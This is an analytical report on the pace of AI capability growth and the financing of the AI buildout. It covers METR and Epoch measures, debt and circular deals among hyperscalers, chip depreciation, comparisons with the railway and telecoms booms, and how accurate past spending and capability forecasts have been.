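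A single release can't establish a new rate, but gains over a longer period have also been faster than the trend. GPT-5, which scores 150 by definition, came out in August 2025. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher 15 months later, when a rate of 14 points a year would have added 17.5. OpenAI measured a rate closer to the trend with its own version of the index, on which its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

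The Epoch index and METR's time horizon don't always move together. In spring 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, and many commentators took this as a break in the trend. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that the same model was close to the trend on the Epoch index, which covers a broader range of tests. Planners would therefore have seen either a leap or an ordinary release, depending on which measure they used.

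### Pretraining loss

A third measure, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, puts the acceleration at a different date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each equal reduction in loss needs a larger multiple of compute than the last.

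OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the models that began solving open mathematical problems about 0.76. Loss is logarithmic, so a loss of 0.91 means that the average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice between e^0.91, or about 2.5, equally likely options. A loss of 0.76 is equivalent to a choice between about 2.1.

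Part of the sevenfold ratio comes from the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the time horizon and the Epoch index rose quickly but loss barely changed, because better reasoning doesn't reduce it. Judged by loss alone, progress would have seemed to nearly stop in 2024 and 2025 and then accelerate sharply.

The recent fall in loss is also hard to convert into effective compute. No model can predict code perfectly, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Under one common scaling law, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would therefore take only about three times as much compute if the floor were zero, but 19 times as much if it were 0.5.

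The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes a concern that the graph may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That change can't explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed how it splits text again. Microsoft has since measured one of its own models on the same data with the same method, which is a start towards an outside check.

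### Whether the acceleration follows the money

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown faster every year since 2023, and it would be natural to credit the extra money with the acceleration in capability. Computing power, which is what the money has to become before it can improve a model, doesn't show the same pattern:

| | Earlier growth | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter | about 6-fold a year (2023) | about 2.5-fold a year (since 2024) |
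| OpenAI's computing power | 4-fold (2024) | 4-fold (2025) |
| METR's time horizon | 3.3-fold a year (2019–2025) | about 10-fold a year (November 2026 estimate) |

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute. For compute alone to produce the recent pace, a developer's compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. There is no sign that this rate has doubled.

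Faster growth in spending therefore can't explain most of the acceleration. Spending still matters, because research also uses compute, and some of its effect may be delayed. Data centres ordered in 2024 came into use in 2025 and 2026, and a developer that saves its new capacity for one large training run gets a sudden improvement from a steady budget. That would fit OpenAI's emphasis on long-term investments as the cause of its falling loss.

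#### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so developers could expand it very quickly. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, and increases the reinforcement learning compute tenfold each year. After two years, reinforcement learning has grown 100-fold, but total compute has only risen from 101 units to 200. A third tenfold increase would take the total to 1,100, so reinforcement learning has to grow more slowly from then on unless the whole budget grows much faster.

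The essay *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning had nearly caught up with pretraining by the time of xAI's Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5. If so, the acceleration would be a one-time boost that put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend. METR's November 2026 estimate counts against this, because more than a year after GPT-5 the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. Reinforcement learning also can't easily explain the fall in pretraining loss, because OpenAI measures that loss before reinforcement learning begins.

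Models also now use more inference compute on each task. If the cost of a task rose faster than the horizon, customers would soon stop paying for the improvement. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that inference scaling of this kind is not the main source of the gains. Epoch AI points out that developers introduced heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute within the same few months, which makes it difficult to measure each one's contribution more exactly.

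#### AI that helps with research

Help from AI can't have caused the acceleration in 2024, when the best models could complete only tasks that take people minutes, but it is a better explanation for 2026. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 depends partly on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that progress then returned to its old rate. The scores of newer internal models made that argument hard to defend.

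According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI labour has doubled the speed of research without running short of compute so far, but thinks a shortage could still slow research later.

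OpenAI has published more detail, and its evidence suggests a smaller role for AI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the company's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing some ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but researchers had gained more agents and more compute by then, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes. The record therefore doesn't show whether the agents or the compute mattered more.

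### Progress on work that is hard to check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can run reinforcement learning on such tasks automatically and at great scale, so progress is fastest in the same fields where it is easiest to measure. According to The Indian Express, developers also compete for high scores on METR's chart, which gives them a reason to favour the skills it covers.

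METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at tasks like these, but nobody has a long enough series of results to calculate a doubling time.

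Even in programming, passing a test is easier than producing work that people will use. METR asked software project maintainers to review AI agents' code fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half.

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work give a more realistic measurement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish real research tasks without help:

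| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is less than a tenth of the 27 hours in METR's tests, but the horizon doubled about every five months, faster than the original seven-month trend. The horizon at 80% success would have risen only from about 13 to 16 minutes, though the data don't cover tasks that short. Researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, in which case the true growth was faster.

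In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is right about the overestimate. His evidence that the gap is widening is strongest at an 80% success rate, which is the more useful standard for a company that can't check everything an agent does. At 50%, seven months of data from one company are too little to distinguish a five-month doubling time from METR's 3.6 months. Success also varies widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

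### How quickly a lead erodes

GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's record on the Epoch index within about a week. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take a few months longer to catch up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the lag varies by skill as well as by model.

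The same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a model that is six months behind has a bit more than half the leader's horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it has less than a third. Published lags also understate the technical lead, because they start from public models and frontier developers have stronger ones they haven't released.

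Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a growing budget can give a developer either a lasting lead or a temporary one, depending on what customers value. They compare a frontier developer, whose training budget grows exponentially, with one whose budget stays flat. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. If a performance measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a benchmark, both developers approach the limit and the gap between them eventually disappears. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only when performance rises very slowly with compute *C*, more slowly than log log *C*.

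The time horizon has no upper limit and rises much faster than that. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that tripling training compute makes the horizon about 1.6 times as long. If one developer triples its training compute every year and another keeps its own constant, the extra compute makes the first developer's horizon 12 times as long after five years, on top of the progress they share. Their scores on a fixed test could become almost identical over the same period.

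Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two programmers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will keep benefiting from the most expensive model. A frontier developer's spending therefore gives it a lasting advantage only with customers like the second programmer. To keep its other customers, the developer has to keep improving its models.

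## Financial-stability analyses: whether the money could stop

Frontier developers have to keep raising money to keep improving their models, and a growing share of the industry's money comes from lenders. Two international institutions have studied what would happen if lenders and shareholders lost confidence: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides banking services and research to central banks.

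The IMF and the BIS both became more worried within a year. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were paying for the boom mainly with their own capital, so a fall in share prices need not spread through the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*. In January 2026 a BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), still described the risks as moderate. In April the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) described hyperscalers' free cash flow as high. By October the IMF wrote that this cash flow was "rapidly declining" and that companies increasingly needed debt, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *IMF Warns of Debt-Fueled AI Spending*.

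Debt financed 9% of the large computing companies' investment in 2024 and 32% by the middle of 2026, according to Arab48's *مخاوف الإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي تمحو 797 مليار دولار* (2026). Hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those from borrowers that rating agencies consider unlikely to default), up from below 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

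### How losses could spread

*Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the BIS's annual report, argues that competition for a market that only a few companies will win pushes them all to spend too much. A BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), models this contest and estimates that companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. If so, a third of the spending is excess, or about $260 billion of the hyperscalers' estimated capex for 2026. The estimate rises to about three times the best level where lower prices attract few extra customers. It would presumably be lower if many developers could be profitable at the same time.

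Some of the companies most exposed to a cut in spending are little known. The engineering and construction contractors that build the data centres have much weaker finances than the hyperscalers. Direct lending funds, which lend to companies but are not banks, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Companies with no connection to AI could suffer too. Shareholders absorb losses before lenders do, so when share prices fall, lenders have less protection and may charge every borrower more. The BIS economists warn that a sharp fall could freeze corporate lending.

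The IMF's October report adds that many investors bought their AI shares with borrowed money. According to Realtid, hedge funds' share positions and loans secured on shares have grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP since 2024. Suppose a fund buys $300 million of AI shares with $100 million of its own money and $200 million of borrowed money. If the shares fall by 20%, the fund loses $60 million and has $40 million of its own money left in a $240 million portfolio. To get back to its original ratio of debt to assets, it has to sell half its shares, which pushes prices down further. In July 2026, lenders to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with concentrated bets on AI, demanded more collateral and forced it to sell.

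The IMF also estimated that, by 2028, a correction would lower global GDP by 0.4%, investment by 1.3% and consumption by 0.6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. That is fairly mild for the world economy, though the IMF notes that debt could make it worse. Its stress test, which combined an AI correction with an energy shock and higher inflation, found banks broadly resilient. But banks with more than a fifth of global banking assets would end the test with less capital than regulators require, according to Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets*.

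### Circular financing

The IMF examined 14 deals since 2023 in which AI suppliers funded their own customers. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity, mostly from hyperscalers investing in financially weaker AI companies, and $650 billion of debt. In return, the suppliers received promises of $1.4 trillion in future purchases. About $320 billion of the debt is linked to the companies that received the investments, including loans that the investors guarantee, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*.

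The three totals measure different things, so their sum would be meaningless, but comparing them is informative. For every dollar of equity, the AI companies promised to buy almost five dollars' worth of chips and cloud services. They can keep those promises only if customers or lenders supply most of the money.

A worked example shows the danger for the supplier. A cloud company buys 10% of a developer for $10 billion. The developer promises to rent $40 billion of computing capacity from the cloud company over four years. The cloud company expects a $16 billion profit from the rental, and it also guarantees a $10 billion loan that the developer uses to buy chips.

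Then a rival releases a better model and the developer loses customers. The developer's value falls by 60%, so the cloud company's stake loses $6 billion. The developer can pay for only half the capacity it promised to rent, which cuts the cloud company's expected profit by $8 billion, or by more if it has already built all of that capacity. The developer also defaults on its loan. The chips that secure the loan sell for only $4 billion, and the cloud company has to pay the other $6 billion. Altogether, the cloud company is $20 billion worse off, twice what it invested. An investor with the same stake but no other ties to the developer would have lost $6 billion.

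If a supplier invests in an AI developer that buys its products and the developer struggles, the investment loses value just as the supplier's expected sales fall. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". While the developer grows, the investment's value and the supplier's expected sales rise together. In its April report, the IMF studied seven companies at the centre of these deals, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Their shares rose by about 12% on average, relative to the wider market, between September and December 2025. Using a statistical model, the IMF attributed 7 percentage points of that rise to the shares moving more closely together.

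Outsiders find the risks hard to measure because companies disclose few of the terms. The BIS economists warn that some borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. Hyperscalers also rent data centres on long leases with exit clauses. If a hyperscaler uses one, the building's owner and its lenders bear the loss.

Demand can be real even when financing is circular. The key measure is how much money comes from customers outside the circle, and it differs greatly between the two largest independent developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $7 billion more than its compute bill. OpenAI's revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs, so it depends much more on investors.

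### The case that the money will keep coming

The hyperscalers are far richer than most companies at the centre of past booms, and their AI spending is bringing in sales. Business Standard reports that third-quarter revenue grew 103% at Google Cloud and 39% at Amazon's cloud division. Revenue at Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Together the three had sales of about $110 billion, $39 billion more than a year earlier. Meta's revenue growth beat forecasts. In The Korea Times' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026), John Bilton of JPMorgan Asset Management said that investors may have overestimated growth but that it was "not going negative in aggregate".

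Cloud growth is less reassuring if much of it comes from developers that the hyperscalers themselves finance. Investment analyst Bret Jensen, quoted by Common Dreams, says that half of the new infrastructure is for OpenAI and Anthropic. The older businesses that pay for the buildout are also slowing. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Amazon's advertising sales grew 11%, the slowest rate since the company began reporting them separately in 2022, and that its online store sales grew only 2%. At Google, AI answers may be drawing users away from the search results that carry its advertisements.

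Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic's nearly $50 billion of debt is the most detailed evidence that lenders will keep lending. Investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were relying on future growth. Some lent before construction of the data centres began, and some lent for the chips without Broadcom's guarantee. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and its losses are reportedly capped at $29 billion.

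Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing equipment in this way by 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The first deal raised $34.5 billion for a little more than one gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts would need up to $690 billion. If lenders wanted the same protection, suppliers would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it, an amount few companies could credibly promise.

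Interest rates have also risen. The US government was paying 5.22% on ten-year bonds in mid-October, up from 4.24% six months earlier, according to Global News' *IMF warns about major economic risks*. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest part of the Anthropic deal and will probably want a higher rate on the next one.

Epoch AI and the IMF describe the same arrangement. A supplier's guarantee makes borrowing easier while developers grow, but passes losses to the supplier if they stop growing. Epoch AI's conclusion that financing won't be the first limit on compute therefore probably holds only while revenue keeps rising.

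### How long chips keep their value

A lender that accepts chips as collateral needs to estimate what they will be worth if the borrower defaults. Reported profits depend on a related estimate, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life. IMF staff divided the value of ten hyperscalers' property and equipment by their yearly depreciation and calculated an average life of about seven years. This average includes buildings, which last much longer than chips, but Alphabet assumes about six years for its servers alone. IMF staff write that AI chips could become obsolete within two years.

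Suppose a company buys $30 billion of chips, which earn $9 billion a year after running costs. The assumed life decides whether the purchase looks profitable:

| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit | Total if the chips really last that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $5 billion | $4 billion | $24 billion profit |
| Three years | $10 billion | −$1 billion | $3 billion loss |

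If the company assumes the chips will last six years but they become worthless after three, it reports $12 billion of profit over those three years and then has to write off the remaining $15 billion of the chips' cost at once. The total loss is still $3 billion, but investors see three years of profit first.

Chips are unlikely to earn the same amount every year, because newer ones do about 30% more computation per dollar each year. If competition reduced the older chips' earnings to match, those earnings would fall by 23% a year. The $30 billion of chips would then earn about $31 billion over six years, barely more than they cost. More than two-thirds of that would come in the first three years, so the chips would lose most of their value by then even if they kept working for all six.

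IMF staff estimated how a shorter equipment life would affect the ten companies, whose fixed assets equal about 46% of their yearly revenue. Spreading the cost of those assets over seven years takes 6.6% of revenue a year, while spreading it over three takes 15.3%. The staff estimate that operating margins would fall by just over 9 percentage points. If fixed assets grew to equal a full year's revenue, a three-year life would eliminate operating profit. If hyperscalers borrowed to replace their equipment sooner, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. IMF staff regard this mainly as a business risk, not an imminent threat to financial stability.

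Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, which supports the longer estimates, but the rise came from a shortage. If funding stopped, the shortage would probably end at about the time lenders were trying to sell failed borrowers' chips. *The AI investment race* models this effect by having companies sell specialised hardware cheaply because few others can use it.

### Railways and telecoms

BIS economists compare the AI buildout with the canal boom of the 1830s, the railway boom of the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. All four began with a real technological advance and ended with a fall in investment and a recession. The railway and telecoms booms are the closest comparisons because both left behind large physical networks:

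| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, around 2000 | US AI investment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment at its height | about 7% of national income | a little over 1% of GDP | just under 2% of GDP so far |
| Fall in shares | railway shares: about two-thirds, 1845–1850 | Nasdaq Composite: 78%, 2000–2002 | Nasdaq 100: more than 5.8% in October |
| Who lost | mainly shareholders | shareholders and lenders, for example at WorldCom | nobody on that scale yet |
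| What remained | about 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, up from about 2,000 in 1844 | fibre-optic cable, most of it unused at first | buildings, power connections and chips |

The comparison shows that investors can lose most of their money on a technology that succeeds. Passengers kept using the railways, and internet companies later got cheap use of cables that bankrupt firms had laid. The assets left by an AI crash would be less durable, because the chips are the most expensive part of a data centre and will be outdated in a few years. The buildings and power connections will remain useful for longer. Two cases can't establish how likely an AI crash is or when one would happen.

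Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after railway share prices. Investors had bought shares by paying a small deposit and promising the rest in instalments, so companies could keep collecting money after share prices fell. AI companies' purchase commitments could similarly sustain spending after a fall in share prices.

### How quickly investors change their minds

At the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Alphabet lost around $500 billion of this in one day, its worst since it listed in 2004. Its search revenue growth had slowed to 12%, from 17% the previous quarter, while its capex had more than doubled in a year. Bond investors also became nervous, and the cost of insuring AI companies' debt against default rose, according to The Korea Times.

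Some of the fall had little to do with doubts about AI demand. Amazon's retail business, for example, disappointed investors. TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* quotes Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers as saying that the shares had been "priced for perfection". At such prices, good results can still disappoint. Microsoft's shares rose on Azure's growth, then lost the whole gain by the end of the next trading day.

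Within weeks, investors were eager to buy shares in Anthropic's record listing. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, which suggests that investors would have bought more at the offer price. This one listing doesn't show whether they had regained confidence in AI as a whole or preferred a fast-growing developer to the companies that build its data centres.

Share prices had fallen similarly in July, when, by Arab48's count, seven large technology companies lost $797 billion in market value in one session after Alphabet raised its capital spending plans and Tesla's profits disappointed. The hyperscalers hardly changed their spending plans over the next three months. A fall in share prices is therefore a poor guide to next quarter's construction, unless it lasts long enough to stop companies from raising money.

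### What would happen if funding stopped

A correction could start if developers find ways to build capable AI with less investment, or if the economic gains are smaller than investors expect, according to an IMF passage quoted by Global News. In the first case, companies could spend less without slowing their models' improvement. In the second, lower revenue would also leave less money for research.

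Suppose the second happens, and investors stop buying new bonds and shares from AI companies at the start of 2027. The hyperscalers could still spend their own earnings. If they went back to spending 45% of their operating cash flow on capex, rather than the 90% that ICICI Bank's researchers expect for 2026, capex would halve to about $365 billion, less than they spent in 2025 but more than in 2024.

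Even then, the world's stock of AI computing power would keep growing. The table below assumes that the amount of computing power that companies buy has grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and that each dollar buys 30% more of it every year. It also assumes that old chips stay in use and that new ones are put to use immediately.

| Spending on chips from 2027 | Stock after one year | Stock after two years |
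|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising on trend | 2.5 times the end-2026 stock | 6.3 times |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Falls by half and stays there | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Stops completely | unchanged | unchanged |

Halving the budget would reduce the first year's growth from 150% to about 40%. In practice, lead times would make the difference smaller at first, and cheaper memory would let the remaining money buy more.

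**Ordered capacity.** If the money stopped, deals without signed financing would end within weeks. Chips already in production would keep arriving for about four months, and installing them would take another three to six. Builders would probably finish data centres that had financing and tenants, since a half-built site earns nothing. They would cancel or postpone most sites where work had not begun. Lenders pay out the loans for Anthropic's leased chips only as racks arrive, so whether they kept paying would depend on the contract's conditions and on Broadcom's guarantee. Anthropic could cancel its contracts with SpaceXAI, which would then have to find another tenant.

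Most existing chips would keep running if investment stopped, because electricity costs little compared with the hardware. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power for a year would use about $700 million of electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour, while its servers and networking cost about $26 billion. Even an owner who could never recover the purchase price would earn more by running the chips than by switching them off. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute and could usually afford to keep it, so forced sales would come mainly from smaller cloud companies and from companies set up to own chips and lease them out.

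Training runs already under way would mostly continue, since the developer has reserved the chips and often has to pay for them anyway. Developers would first cancel runs that depended on new data centres. Research would bear most of the later cuts, because inference brings in revenue and training doesn't. Anthropic could hold out for longer than OpenAI because it has higher revenue and the cash from its listing. The public would still see new models for some months. If compute then grew half as fast, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that time horizons would take about twice as long to double.

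**Prices.** Chip rental prices would probably fall within a few months, as new chips arrived and developers stopped bidding for them. Memory prices would fall more slowly where customers have multi-year contracts, unless they defaulted or renegotiated. Prices for AI services could rise or fall. Developers short of cash might limit free use and raise subscription prices, while surviving companies with cheap compute could undercut them by running open-weight models. A business that uses AI would therefore be more at risk from its supplier failing or withdrawing a product than from a general shortage of compute.

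The largest gap in new capacity would appear long after the funding stopped. Because sites take time to build, if no new projects started in 2027, few sites would open in 2028 and 2029. Even if investors had regained confidence by then, developers would still have to wait for the next sites to be built.

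## Forecasting records: what predictions of spending and capability have been worth

A company that orders a data centre has to guess how much computing it will need in two years, and its lenders have to guess whether it will be able to pay. They can draw on four kinds of forecast, which take different things as given:

| Kind of forecast | Example | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Company guidance | Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 | The company keeps to its plan and suppliers deliver on time |
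| Analysts' estimates | Hyperscalers will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 | Guidance is roughly right, and later spending follows revenue and funding |
| Trend extrapolation | The time horizon will double every seven months | The growth rate stays the same |
| Expert judgement | A panel's median date for human-level AI is 2050 | The experts know something beyond the trends and read the question alike |

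Many forecasts of each kind are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### What companies expect to spend

Companies' guidance should be the most accurate of the four because they control their own budgets, but in January the four largest hyperscalers underestimated their 2026 capex by about an eighth. They sometimes overestimate too. Microsoft expected to spend $50 billion between July and September but spent $45.2 billion because of late deliveries, according to United Daily News' *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

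The companies have so far given only hints about 2027. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet as expecting a significant increase. He thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will probably spend $1 trillion between them. Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and to fall in fiscal 2029, when it plans to pay for growth without outside money.

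Guidance also affects share prices. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised the top of its 2026 range from $190 billion to $205 billion. Managers who want to avoid such falls have a reason to announce increases in small steps, so guidance may be too low even when a company's internal plans are accurate.

### How far analysts had to revise their estimates

In August 2026 Barron's found that analysts' capex estimates for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183% across five companies since the first estimates for that year, as Mint (2026) reports. Over the past decade the average revision was an increase of 33%.

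Analysts' estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending rose the most, by 266%, from $82 billion to $301 billion. The original estimate was less than half of what Alphabet now expects to spend in 2026. Estimates rose by 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft.

The 183% figure gives Oracle as much weight as Amazon, which spends far more. It also measures how much the analysts revised their estimates, and nobody can calculate their final error until the companies have spent the money. The early estimates were clearly much too low. Goldman Sachs' strategists believe the current ones are too, and they may be right, but a run of upward revisions doesn't prove it. Adding a third to every estimate would have worked well for a planner since 2024, but it would work very badly in the first year that companies cut back.

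### Spending forecasts for 2027 and later

Forecasts of spending in 2027 range from about $1.1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion. The lowest figures are a Bank of America estimate, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), and the analyst consensus in a Vanguard chart. Goldman Sachs' strategists expect somewhat more, according to Al Bayan (2026), as does Colette Kress of Nvidia in an August forecast reported by *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to these companies, so it knows their orders well, but it also gains if investors expect high spending. The highest figure comes from the market researcher TrendForce, in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

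| Forecaster | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst consensus | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion (+42%) | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year to 2030 |
| Bank of America | Hyperscalers | | up to $1.16 trillion | |
| Goldman Sachs strategists | Hyperscalers | about $810 billion | about $1.25 trillion (+54%) | $1.4 trillion in 2028 (+12%) |
| Nvidia | Five largest hyperscalers | | about $1.3 trillion | |
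| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion (+60%) | |

The Goldman Sachs dollar figures for 2026 and 2027 follow from its growth rates and its total for 2028.

Much of the range comes from which companies each forecast counts. TrendForce adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the usual five American hyperscalers but leaves out SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres. SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Including SpaceX would raise the analyst consensus by a quarter.

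Higher prices account for some of the growth. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise by only about 36%. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more. Some of that increase buys larger and faster systems, but TrendForce also cites shortages and more expensive memory. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* notes that TrendForce had previously forecast 50% growth in capex for 2027. TrendForce raised this to 60%, partly because of higher equipment prices. Some of the upward revision therefore reflects higher prices for the same equipment.

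Forecasts that extend past 2027 show growth almost stopping soon afterwards. The analyst consensus is that capex will grow by 9% in 2028, fall by 8% in 2029 and grow by 9% in 2030. Goldman Sachs' strategists expect growth to drop from 54% to 12% within a year. These forecasts aren't independent, because analysts all work from the same company guidance. Analysts also seem to have expected a plateau before, at a much lower level, since their first forecast for Alphabet was $82 billion.

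Growth does have to slow at some point. If capex kept rising by 87% a year, the rate expected for 2026, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028. Goldman Sachs' strategists list shortages of electricity, labour and memory, and restrictions on building data centres, among the possible limits. They also estimate that people and businesses would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for hyperscalers to earn strong returns. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $108 billion a year. Other companies sell AI applications too, but total spending is still far below $1 trillion a year.

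Spending in 2028 depends heavily on when growth slows. From $1.25 trillion in 2027, 12% growth would bring it to $1.4 trillion, another year of 54% growth to $1.9 trillion, and a 20% fall to $1 trillion. The difference between the last two is more than hyperscalers will spend in all of 2026. Earlier technology buildouts don't narrow the range much. Goldman Sachs' economists put their peaks anywhere between 2% and 5% of GDP, and expect AI investment to rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028.

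### One-year forecasts of capability

Around the start of 2025, 421 people filled in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, predicting what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
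| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
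| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Some respondents had an advantage because scores for OpenAI's o3 model came out while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an OpenAI figure that was several months old. The three companies' actual revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. It then grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the right starting point.

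Respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who followed the AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Surprisingly for such an enthusiastic group, they underestimated revenue. They also overestimated public concern roughly threefold.

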